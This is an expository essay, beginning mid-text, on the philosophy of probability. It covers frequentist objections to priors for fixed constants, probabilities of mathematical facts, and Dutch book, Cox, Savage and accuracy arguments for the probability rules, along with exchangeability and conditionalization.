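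Some frequentists refuse to take this step. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discussed it with readers in the comments on her Error Statistics blog post *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*. The statistician Andrew Gelman had described an ideal prior as a distribution over all the settings in which he might use a model. Mayo asked what this could mean if the parameter is a fixed constant. To another reader she described an urn of hypotheses, a certain percentage of which are true. That percentage is the probability of drawing a true hypothesis at random. She argued that it is a fallacy to assign this probability to the particular hypothesis drawn.

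Mayo is right that the share of true hypotheses in a collection is different from the probability that a particular one is true. But a doctor who tells a patient "there is a 15% chance that you are ill" also takes a rate among people who test positive and applies it to one person. A frequentist who allows this for patients but not for hypotheses needs a reason to treat them differently. Mayo's reason is that scientists want to know how well they have tested a particular hypothesis, and the share of true hypotheses in a mixed collection does not measure that. This is a good reason to ignore the number in many scientific problems, but it doesn't show that the number is meaningless.

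### Whether Neyman's definition is the only one

Neyman's conclusion follows from his definition of probability, but he did not think anyone had to accept that definition. In a footnote to *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* he wrote that several theories of probability "may be and actually are legitimate", even though they sometimes contradict one another. He compared them to geometries. The angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and not in others, yet mathematicians regard all of these geometries as sound. He thought the choice between theories was a matter of taste, although convenience and empirical facts influence it when people want to apply one. He called the use of a flat prior "perfectly justifiable" within a theory such as Jeffreys's. His claim that priors for constants have no meaning applied only to his own theory.

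Jeffreys's theory makes probability a relation between a claim and some body of information. An economist in 1937 could use knowledge of wages and rents to give the London claim a probability of, say, 0.8. Better figures would change that probability but not the average income of 1935. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician and defender of Bayesian methods, held a similar view, although he regarded probabilities as personal. In the summary that Error Statistics reprints, Lindley defines statistics as the study of uncertainty and uses probability to measure uncertainty about parameters as well as data. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes treated probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information. He protested that critics kept accusing Bayesians of supposing that a constant varies, when a distribution only spreads probability over the values that the constant might have.

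The physicist D. M. Appleby illustrates the difference with a lottery in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*. Alice buys one ticket out of a million and wins, though she could not reasonably have expected to. Her win does not refute that statement about her expectations, because it concerns what it made sense to think beforehand. In the same way, someone in 1935 who gave even odds on a claim about London may have judged the evidence well, whatever the average turned out to be.

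This answers the charge that Bayesians treat constants as variable. But their probabilities still lack the property Neyman valued most, that a probability predicts a frequency. Bayesians therefore need a separate argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

Appleby also argues that frequentists depend on single-case probabilities without admitting it. If a sequence consisted of a few thousand tosses of a coin followed by endless rolls of a die, with a 1 on the die counting as "heads", nobody would expect the share of heads in the first part to continue in the second. We do expect it to continue when every trial is a toss of the same coin, because we assume that the probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss. Appleby objects that this probability cannot stay the same if it is not defined for any single toss.

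Neyman had a partial answer. He assumed only that a mathematical set represents the experiment well enough for the set's proportions to match the observed frequencies, and he thought this had to be checked empirically for each kind of experiment. The philosopher of science Louis Vervoort takes the same view in *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), where he treats the stability of frequencies as something close to a law of nature. This avoids the problem of the single toss. But people have only limited evidence for believing that this coin will go on behaving as it has, and a frequentist cannot say how probable that claim is.

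In an article dated September 2026, Vervoort tries to make the frequency interpretation of probability the basic one. He defines probability only for events that are or could be repeated under similar conditions and whose frequencies stabilize. He replaces von Mises's infinite sequences with finite ones whose frequencies stay within a stated precision. He also specifies the conditions in more detail than von Mises did, dividing them into the object, whatever sets it going and whatever registers the result. For example, a die always placed on the table with the one facing up is a different system from a thrown die and has different probabilities. His main reason for starting with frequencies is that scientists measure every experimental probability as a frequency.

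That is a strong reason in physics, and Vervoort says his subject is probability in natural science. He thinks a consistent Bayesianism like Jaynes's can be unified with his account. He suggests the word "likelihood" instead for everyday talk about how probable it is that a certain person will do something, which is confusing because statisticians already use that word for P(E|H). The definition excludes a claim about one house fire from the start, so it is not evidence that Bayesians are wrong to give such claims a number.

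Other frequentists do want to speak about single cases. In Matloff's exchange with the biostatistician Frank Harrell in March 2025, Arman Oganisian asked what to tell a doctor who wants the probability that the patient now in the clinic will relapse within a year. Matloff would say that a certain percentage of people like this patient relapse, and add that unknown factors may make this case different. Oganisian replied that this was a valid frequentist answer to a question the doctor had not asked. The only other frequentist answer he could see was that the probability is either 0% or 100% and that they would know which in a year, and he said no doctor would work with him again if he gave it. Matloff also rejected that answer as wrong.

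Harrell argued that life and gambling consist of playing the odds in situations that occur once. A poker player judges the chance of winning this hand against these opponents, and neither will recur. Matloff replied that a lifetime contains many unlike situations with a probability of about 0.22, and that together these form a long run, much as tosses of many different fair coins do. But one can check each coin by tossing it repeatedly, while a player can put a single poker hand among the 0.22 cases only after giving that hand a probability of 0.22. The long run can then show whether the player's judgements were good, but it can't be what 0.22 meant when the player assigned it.

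### The 1000th decimal as a problem for Bayesians

Neyman's example from π causes more trouble for Bayesians than his example from London. The average income in London could have been £90 or £400, so an economist can spread probability over several values, but the 1000th decimal of π had to be 9. The standard rules of probability give probability 1 to whatever is true in every possible case, which includes every mathematical truth. A Bayesian who follows them must therefore give probability 1 to a 9 and 0 to a 5, as Neyman did, though for a different reason. Somebody in 1937 who gave each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 was breaking these rules, even though that seems sensible.

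It is also not enough to say that probability depends on the available evidence. The statistician William Briggs, in *Classical Frequentist Statistics*, argues that probability is always relative to what we assume. A man's probability of a heart attack by the age of 70 would be 0 or 1 for someone who knew everything about his arteries and future meals, but it is somewhere in between for the rest of us. Briggs adds that, given 7 + x = 11, the probability that x = 5 must be 0. By the same reasoning, the definition of π is enough to give a 5 in the 1000th decimal place a probability of 0, yet mathematicians in 1937 knew the definition and could not work out the digit. Briggs also claims that subjective Bayesian theory would permit some other probability in the arithmetic example. The standard rules do not, because 7 + x = 11 and x = 5 cannot both be true.

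People do need to express doubt about mathematics. The 707 decimals that Neyman took as known came from William Shanks, who calculated them by hand in the nineteenth century. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson found that they were wrong from the 528th place onwards. A careful person in 1937 would rightly have been a little less than certain of Shanks's 600th digit, but the standard rules allow only a probability of 0 or 1 for any claim about that digit.

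Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book had revived belief-based probability, raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to calculate the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

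The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a solution in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having put the two together, so B may still be in doubt for that person. On this version, a 5 in the 1000th place was possible in 1937 and could have a probability of 1/10. The drawback is that the weaker rules allow beliefs that contradict each other in a way the person has not noticed, and a better mathematician could win bets from that person with no risk.

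*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The paper describes the algorithm as a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays a dollar if a statement is true, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

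The algorithm has been proved to meet this condition and to give prices that obey the ordinary rules of probability in the limit. For remote digits of π that no quick method can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10. If it stayed well below that for digit after digit, a trader could grow rich by buying a ticket on each, because about a tenth of the tickets would pay. The probability of a single digit thus rests on a long series of similar digits, much as in Neyman's random draw from the decimals. The guarantee also concerns only the long run, so it sets no limit on how wrong the price for the 1000th decimal may be on a given day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

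## Why degrees of belief should follow the probability rules

Proportions automatically obey the rules of probability, but a person's degrees of belief may not. A Bayesian who assigns a probability to a claim about what caused a particular house fire must therefore explain how to measure a person's belief in that claim and why the resulting numbers should obey the rules.

### Measuring belief by what people would do

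Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1926) begins by conceding much to the frequentists. He thought that when people say the probability of recovering from smallpox is three-quarters, they mean that three-quarters of patients recover. He suspected that statisticians and logicians were using the word "probability" for two subjects, and he was writing about partial belief.

Ramsey measured a belief by how far the person would act on it. He rejected measuring it by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. The person need never act on the belief, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

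Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is right but isn't sure, and who sees someone across the fields to ask. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour they will accept. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 100 units more to them than reaching the wrong one, and the longest detour they would make is equivalent to losing 30 units. Their degree of belief that they are on the right road is then 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. With that belief, walking on without asking carries a 0.3 probability of losing 100 units, so the average loss is 30, the same as for the detour.

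The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to measure degrees of belief. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he asks a person to name a price for a ticket that pays 100 lire if some event occurs. The person must be willing to buy or sell at that rate, whatever the stake. If the price is 30 lire, they will either pay 30 for the ticket or accept 30 and owe 100 if the event occurs, and their degree of belief is 0.30. Because they don't know which side they will have to take, they have no reason to name a price that is too high or too low.

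The ticket doesn't have to be about a chance process. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* quotes a 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote that the uncertainty may be about the future, about past events that went unnoticed or were forgotten, or even about something a person could work out but won't bother to.

Ramsey considered betting a sound way in principle to measure degrees of belief, but an inexact one. A second thousand pounds is usually worth less to a person than the first. Some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. Very small stakes avoid the first problem, but then people can't be bothered with the bet.

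Ramsey therefore replaced money with the person's own preferences. He started with a claim whose truth the person does not care about, and on which they are equally willing to bet either way for the same prizes. Their degree of belief in that claim is 1/2, so gambles on it can be used to compare the values of prizes. Suppose the person is indifferent between two such gambles, one giving A if the claim is true and D if it is false, the other giving B if it is true and C if it is false. Then A exceeds B in value by as much as C exceeds D. Repeating such comparisons gives a numerical scale for the person's values, which can then be used to measure their degree of belief in any other claim. If they are indifferent between a sure prize worth 70 and a gamble worth 100 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, their degree of belief in it is 0.7. Ramsey derived the rules of probability from a short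 list of axioms about such preferences.

### A Dutch book

Ramsey mentioned, almost in passing, that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the probability rules. De Finetti made this point central to his account. The bettor would use a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the person finds acceptable individually but that together lose them money whatever happens.

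Let H be the claim that a cigarette started the fire. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is false. An opponent sells them both:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on not-H, bought for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The opponent needs no information about the fire, and nobody has to imagine a series of fires. The buyer has paid 1.10 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1. If the prices were 0.40 and 0.50, the opponent would buy both tickets from the person for 0.90 and collect 1. Only prices that add up to 1 prevent a certain loss. De Finetti's example was a match with three possible results. With prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 for a win, a draw and a loss, an opponent pays 90 lire and is certain to collect 100. With prices of 0.50,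 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent collects 110 lire and pays out 100.

The other rules follow from similar bets. Someone who prices a ticket on a certainty at 0.90 will sell it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. Someone who sets a negative price will pay another person to take a ticket that can never be worth less than zero. When A and B can't both be true, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay the same as a single ticket on "A or B". If the person prices the pair differently from the single ticket, an opponent can sell them the more expensive option and buy the cheaper one from them for a guaranteed profit.

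Bayes' theorem also needs the definition of conditional probability, and a Dutch book can support that too. Ramsey explained a person's degree of belief in H given E roughly as the odds they would accept on H in a bet that counts only if E is true. Such bets, he noted, were common in the eighteenth century. Let c be the price of a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, with a full refund if E turns out to be false. Two ordinary tickets produce exactly the same payments. One pays 1 if H and E are both true, and the other pays c if E is false. Together they cost P(H and E) + c × (1 − P(E)). Setting this equal to c gives

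c = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose a person has P(E) = 0.5 and P(H and E) = 0.3. Their price c for a ticket that pays 1 if H and E are both true, and is refunded if E is false, should then be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If they pay 0.70 for this ticket, they will also sell two tickets that together have the same payouts: one that pays 1 if H and E are both true, for 0.30, and one that pays 0.70 if E is false, for 0.35. They receive 0.65 for the pair, so they lose 0.05 in every case. This argument applies to prices held at one time. Whether a person who learns that E is true should then adopt the old conditional price as their new degree of belief in H is a separate question.

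The danger of a Dutch book is a reason to obey the rules only if people who obey them are safe from it. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that when a person's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Weighted by the person's own probabilities, the average gain from each bet is zero, so the average gain from any finite set of bets is also zero. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative average.

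The restriction to finitely many bets suited de Finetti, who did not think probabilities had to obey Kolmogorov's extension of the addition rule to infinitely many claims. He gave the example of the distance between a whole number and the largest square that does not exceed it. Any particular distance, such as 5, has a limiting frequency of zero among the whole numbers, yet every number has some distance.

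### What a sure loss proves

A person whose beliefs break the probability rules can avoid a sure loss by declining to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists reasons why a person might decline bets that match their beliefs. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus may be willing to risk two dollars on either of two bets but not on both. Selling a betting ticket can also be worth more than buying one at the same price, because the seller has the money until the bet is settled. A person who breaks the rules may also be confident that they will never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

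The person could even profit if an opponent bought the 0.60 and 0.50 tickets instead of selling them, because the person would collect 1.10 and pay out 1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. He repairs the argument by proposing that people should accept bets they consider fair or better than fair. Someone with prices of 0.60 and 0.40 will then buy the two tickets if they are on sale at 0.55 and 0.35, and gain 0.10 for certain. So people who obey the rules can also make sure gains, but only those who break them accept sure losses.

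Another objection is that willingness to bet isn't belief. A person who finds gambling distressing may refuse a bet on something they firmly believe. Betting and belief can also differ when someone must name a price. If they know that a mathematical claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but have no idea which, a price of 1/2 exposes them to a sure loss, while 0 or 1 might be right. Yet their degree of belief seems to be 1/2. In *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), edited by Pettigrew and Weisberg, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum writes that his colleagues have moved away from de Finetti's definition of belief as a betting rate. They now tend to treat betting as one aspect of having a degree of belief, alongside its connections to other actions and attitudes.

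Many defenders of the argument therefore treat the bets as a way to expose inconsistent valuations, and some of them read Ramsey this way too. The person who pays 0.60 and 0.50 for two tickets values the pair at 1.10 when considering each ticket separately, but at 1 when they notice that one of them must win. This inconsistency is a fault even if nobody exploits it, so the objection that the person could avoid bookmakers no longer applies. But the argument still assumes that people should value a bet by averaging its payoffs, weighted by their degrees of belief, and the standard formula gives not-H the weight 1 − P(H). The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that this builds part of the conclusion into the premises.

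### Savage's axioms for choice

Leonard Savage's 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, derives degrees of belief from a person's preferences between acts, where an act determines what the person gets in each possible state of the world. Seven axioms restrict these preferences. The person must be able to rank any two acts, and must not rank them in a circle. If two acts give the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. Someone who would rather bet on A than on B for one prize should still prefer A when the prize changes. Savage also assumed that one can divide the possible states into events so improbable that changing the result in any one of them would not reverse a given preference.

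He proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and a numerical value to every result, and always took the act with the highest average value. The axioms do not refer to probability, yet they imply that only one set of probabilities fits the person's choices in this way.

The best-known objection comes from an experiment that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black. Offered the prize for "black or yellow" or for "red or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first requires P(red) to be larger than P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) to be larger than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) must be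 larger than P(red). The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, so these people also violate the sure-thing principle. Savage's defenders can answer that the axioms are advice and that people make mistakes. But preferring known odds to unknown ones does not seem confused in the way that paying 1.10 to get 1 back does.

Savage's uniqueness result also depends on treating a prize as worth the same in every state. Suppose that money would be worth twice as much to a householder after a fire as without one. If they are just willing to bet at even odds that their house will burn down, their degree of belief in a fire is 1/3, not 1/2. Their choices alone don't show whether this description is right or whether money is worth the same to them either way and their degree of belief is 1/2. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects more generally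 that arguments like Savage's and Dutch book arguments both connect beliefs with preferences, which are not clearly relevant to whether a belief is reasonable.

### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that involves neither bets nor preferences. He supposed that a single number measures how plausible a claim is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.

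Let F be the function that combines the last two numbers. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C". Let x be the plausibility of A, y that of B given A, and z that of C given both. One can combine A with B before bringing in C, or combine B with C before bringing in A. The answers should agree, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication satisfies this equation. So does addition, but addition is just multiplication on a logarithmic scale. Cox proved that if F is smooth enough, some change of scale turns it into multiplication. Given the assumption about "not A", the scale can also be chosen so that the plausibilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Any measure of plausibility that meets these assumptions is therefore a probability, possibly on another scale, such as odds.

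In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in the proof. He constructed plausibilities for a world with twelve possible states. They satisfied Cox's assumptions, but no change of scale could turn them into probabilities. The equation for F has to hold only for values of x, y and z that belong to actual claims. A finite world has only finitely many such values, and F need not satisfy the equation between them.

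The mathematician Jeff Paris had already avoided the problem in a 1994 book by assuming that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value in their range, which requires infinitely many claims. Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin instead allowed people to refine a finite world by adding new distinctions, and required the plausibilities to remain consistent afterwards. This seems a modest requirement, since anyone thinking about a house fire can also think about some unrelated coin tosses. Neither repair defends Cox's starting assumption that one number measures the plausibility of each claim. Someone who thinks that two claims about quite different subjects are neither equally plausible nor one more plausible than the other will reject that assumption, and the argument with it.

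### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that degrees of belief that break the probability rules are less accurate than they need to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The closer the estimate is to the truth value, the more accurate it is.

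One way to measure the error is to square each gap and add the squares. Someone who gives 0.60 to H and 0.50 to not-H has an error of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if H is true, and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if H is false. Taking 0.05 off both numbers reduces the error in either case:

| Degrees of belief in H and not-H | Error if H is true | Error if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

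So the person can know, without learning anything about the fire, that 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate. If someone's numbers already add up to 1, no other pair is certain to be more accurate. If the numbers are p for H and 1 − p for not-H, they have the smallest average error when the errors if H is true and if H is false are weighted by p and 1 − p. A pair with a smaller error in both cases would have a smaller average, so no such pair exists. De Finetti knew the result for squared errors, and Joyce extended it to a class of error measures.

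The main objection is that the result depends on how one measures error. Suppose we add up the gaps without squaring them, and that exactly one of three causes, a cigarette, an electrical fault or arson, started the fire. Giving each cause a probability of 1/3 produces a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Giving each 0 produces an error of only 1, whichever is true, so on this measure it is better to break the rules. Joyce later replied, roughly, that it is sometimes plainly right to give three possibilities 1/3 each, as with a fair lottery that has three tickets, so a measure that always scores zeros as better is a bad measure of accuracy. This is a good reason to reject that measure, but it assumes that the right beliefs about lotteries follow the probability rules.

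The argument shows that something is wrong with the original beliefs, but it doesn't show which beliefs the person should adopt instead. Suppose that good evidence supports exactly 0.60 for H. Every pair of numbers that is more accurate than 0.60 and 0.50, whether or not H is true, has a different number for H. The pair 0.60 and 0.40 is not among them, because its error if H is false is 0.72, which is larger than the original pair's. A person who only tries to beat the original beliefs in both cases may therefore move away from the evidence.

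### What the arguments support together

Savage's and Cox's arguments end with an exact number for each claim, and the other two start with one. Ramsey recognized that this was unrealistic and left the mathematics of his system unfinished because its results were only roughly valid. A more realistic account gives a person two prices, one for buying and one for selling. They might buy a ticket on H for 0.55 or less, sell one for 0.65 or more, and do neither in between. If they also buy tickets on not-H for 0.35 or less and sell them for 0.45 or more, nobody can make a Dutch book against them, because they pay at most 0.90 for the pair and charge at least 1.10. We can represent this person by a set of probability assignments, each of which obeys the rules and gives H a value between 0.55 and 0.65. Such a person can also make the same choices as Ellsberg's subjects. We can therefore keep the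 probability rules while giving up the idea that each person has one exact degree of belief in each claim.

Obeying the rules doesn't make beliefs true. Someone who gives 0.01 to H and 0.99 to not-H is safe from any Dutch book, but if H is true their total squared error is about 1.96, far worse than the 0.41 of someone who breaks the rules with 0.60 and 0.50. Ramsey compared the rules to formal logic, which people can use to work out what follows from their opinions but not which opinions to hold. He wanted a further standard, which he applied to habits of thought. If someone has a habit of inferring that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. His theory therefore also uses frequencies, to judge how good a belief is.

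The four arguments have different weak points. A refusal to gamble doesn't affect Cox's theorem or the accuracy argument, and the gap Halpern found in Cox's theorem doesn't affect the betting argument. The agreement among the four is therefore some evidence that the rules don't depend on a peculiarity of betting. It is no evidence that degrees of belief should be single exact numbers, because all four arguments assume this. Together they support the conclusion that if a person uses one number for each claim to price bets, guide choices or estimate what is true, numbers that break the rules serve that purpose badly. This conclusion needs some fairly strong assumptions about how the person values bets or measures error, and it doesn't imply that everyone must have such numbers.

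That is still enough to answer the objection that a probability for a fixed claim has no meaning, because the arguments apply equally to the house fire and to a coin toss. But it does not provide a number that predicts how often something will happen, which is what Neyman wanted.

### Exchangeability and the "unknown probability" of a coin

Statisticians often speak of the unknown probability that a bent coin lands heads. Neyman could treat this as a constant and ask how to estimate it. But de Finetti denied that there were objective probabilities to estimate. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, says de Finetti also rejected the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones. If a probability is only someone's degree of belief, it is hard to see how that person could fail to know it.

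De Finetti's solution begins with the judgement that the order of heads and tails does not affect a sequence's probability. Suppose a person considers HHT, HTH and THH equally probable, and more generally gives the same probability to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. De Finetti called such tosses "equivalent" in his 1937 essay, translated into English as *Foresight* (reprinted in 1992), and statisticians now call them exchangeable. The judgement does not refer to chances, and one can test for it by asking the person to price tickets on particular sequences.

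De Finetti proved that if a person judges the tosses exchangeable however long the series continues, then their probability for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side is an average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k) over all values of θ, weighted by F. The person's beliefs determine F completely. The same formula applies to someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads on every toss and has the prior F for θ.

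To see why, imagine a million tosses. If the person knew the total number of heads, exchangeability would make every arrangement of them equally probable. The first few tosses would then be like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of a million balls, with a known number marked "heads". With so many balls, putting each one back would make almost no difference, so the draws are nearly independent, and θ is the share of balls marked "heads". The person doesn't know θ, and F describes their beliefs about it.

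"Unknown probability" then means the proportion of heads in a very long series, which is an ordinary fact that a person can be unsure about. Believers in objective chances and sceptics can both accept this meaning. In the 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* also quotes, de Finetti described the theorem as a bridge between his approach and the old one. He thought the old approach gave hardly any way to state its own assumption that the tosses are equally probable and independent, because frequencies do not define either notion for a single toss.

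The theorem also shows how such a person learns from experience. Suppose that F gives equal weight to all values of θ, as Bayes did for his table. The formula gives HHH a probability of 1/4 and HHT a probability of 1/12. After two heads, the probability of a third is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, which agrees with Laplace's rule of succession. The tosses are not independent for this person, since each result changes what they expect from the next toss.

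Exchangeability over an endless series is a strong assumption. Suppose an urn holds one red and one white ball, and someone draws both, one at a time. Red-white and white-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but the series cannot continue past two draws, and no F fits it. Red-red and white-white both have probability 0. The formula gives red-red a probability of 0 only if all the weight is on θ = 0, and white-white a probability of 0 only if all the weight is on θ = 1, so it cannot give both.

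The order of events often matters. De Finetti, criticising the frequentists, imagined a list of all the children born in a country, in order of birth, noting whether each survived its first year. If infant mortality falls steadily towards zero, the limiting frequency of deaths is zero, which is of no use to a company insuring children now. A Bayesian should not judge these births exchangeable, because a child born earlier is in more danger than one born later.

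Someone who wrongly judges that the order of the tosses doesn't matter may never discover the mistake by using the formula. Suppose that a device strictly alternates heads and tails, and that a person with the flat F watches it 1,000 times. After 500 heads and 500 tails, they still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, though anyone looking at the sequence could predict the result. To learn the pattern, they would have had to start with some probability that order matters.

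## Changing belief when evidence arrives

The arguments for obeying the rules of probability concern the beliefs a person holds at one time. Bayes' theorem follows from those rules, so it also constrains only beliefs held at the same time. Suppose a fire investigator gives a probability of 0.5 to H, the claim that a cigarette started a house fire. A search tomorrow will show whether there is a cigarette end in the sofa, which is claim E. Today the investigator's P(H|E) is 0.8. If they learn E tomorrow and change P(H) to 0.6, they break no rule of probability. Today's numbers satisfy the theorem, and so do tomorrow's, with P(E) = 1 and both P(H) and P(H|E) equal to 0.6.

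Ian Hacking pointed out this missing step in 1967, in the same paper that proposed weaker rules for beliefs about mathematics. He called it the dynamic assumption of personalism and observed that the usual betting argument did not support it. Philosophers now call it conditionalization, the rule that a person who learns exactly E should adopt their old P(H|E) as their new degree of belief in H. Ramsey had noticed in 1926 that the two numbers could differ, because learning E may, for psychological reasons, change a person's whole system of beliefs.

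The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the rule into steps. The person drops every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to 0, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1:

| Possibility | Before the search | After finding a cigarette end |
|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| E without H | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H without E | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 |

The odds between the two surviving possibilities remain 4 to 1, because E is true in both and learning it gives no reason to favour either.

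### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose a person has P(E) = 0.5 and P(H|E) = 0.8 but plans to move to P(H) = 0.6 on learning E. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers three trades, each at a price the person considers fair when they make it. Today the person pays 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, with a full refund if E is false, and 0.05 for a ticket that pays 0.10 if E is true. Tomorrow, if E is true, they sell the ticket on H back for 0.60. The person loses 0.15 if E is true and 0.05 if E is false.

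| Trade | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H, bought for 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 (refunded) |
| Ticket on H, sold back for 0.60 | +0.60 | no sale |
| Ticket on E, bought for 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Without the small ticket on E, the person would lose 0.20 if E is true and break even if E is false. The small ticket moves part of the loss to the case where E is false. If the person planned to move up to 0.9, the bookmaker would reverse the two trades in the ticket on H, buying it for 0.80 and selling it back for 0.90, but would still sell the small ticket on E. The person would then lose 0.05 whether or not E is true. A person who plans to conditionalize is safe, because any bet they will accept tomorrow is equivalent to a refundable bet they consider fair today, and today's prices obey the rules.

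The bookmaker has to know which way the person will move. Suppose that on learning E the person will move to either 0.7 or 0.9, considers these equally likely, and accepts no bets on which it will be. The two numbers average 0.8, and no set of bets on H and E then guarantees the person a loss. So the argument counts against a fixed plan to depart from P(H|E), but it doesn't rule out a departure that nobody could have predicted.

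The standard Dutch book argument also assumes that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, which is unrealistic because people misread reports. The philosopher Michael Rescorla found a version that does not need this assumption, and Pettigrew (2020) generalized it to other kinds of belief change.

### Planning for accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, judged plans for changing belief by how accurate the resulting beliefs would be. A person has a list of things they might learn, exactly one of which is true, and a plan gives a set of beliefs for each. The person rates each plan by its average accuracy, weighted by their current degrees of belief.

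Say that the person will give H the number x on learning E. By today's lights H has probability 0.8 if E is true, so the average squared error is

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)².

If your probability for a claim is 0.8, the squared error you expect from a degree of belief x is 0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x². This is smallest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. At x = 0.6 it is 0.20. Squared error is one of the measures of accuracy on which anyone whose beliefs obey the probability rules expects their own beliefs to be more accurate than any others. Greaves and Wallace proved that plans to conditionalize have the highest expected accuracy on every such measure. The beliefs you reach by conditionalizing also obey the probability rules, so once you hold them you will expect them to be more accurate than any others.

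Peter Brown had proved a practical counterpart in 1976. If someone will have to make a decision after the evidence arrives, they expect to do at least as well by conditionalizing first as by following any other plan. For example, the investigator may know that a ticket on H will be on sale tomorrow for 0.70. Today they think the ticket would be worth 0.80 if E is true, so they want to buy it in that case. If they learned E but moved to a belief of 0.6 instead, they would refuse it.

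A plan for changing beliefs can have poor average accuracy and still turn out well. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) therefore looked for a more serious fault in plans that don't conditionalize. They scored a person's present and planned beliefs together by adding up the errors, and argued that for any combination that doesn't conditionalize, some combination that does is more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

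The investigator's numbers can illustrate this. Let us score only three beliefs: today's belief in E (0.5), today's belief in "H and E" (0.4), and the planned belief in H on learning E (0.6). These don't fit together, since 0.4 / 0.5 is 0.8. The numbers 0.535, 0.348 and 0.65 do fit, and their total squared error is smaller in every case:

| What is true | Error of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | Error of 0.535, 0.348, 0.65 |
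|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| E without H | 0.770 | 0.760 |
| Not E | 0.410 | 0.407 |

The better combination changes today's beliefs as well as the plan. Keeping the beliefs at 0.5 and 0.4 and planning to move to 0.8 would not be better in every case, because the error is 1.05 if E is true and H is false. So the argument shows that a mismatch between present beliefs and plans is a mistake, but not which of them is at fault.

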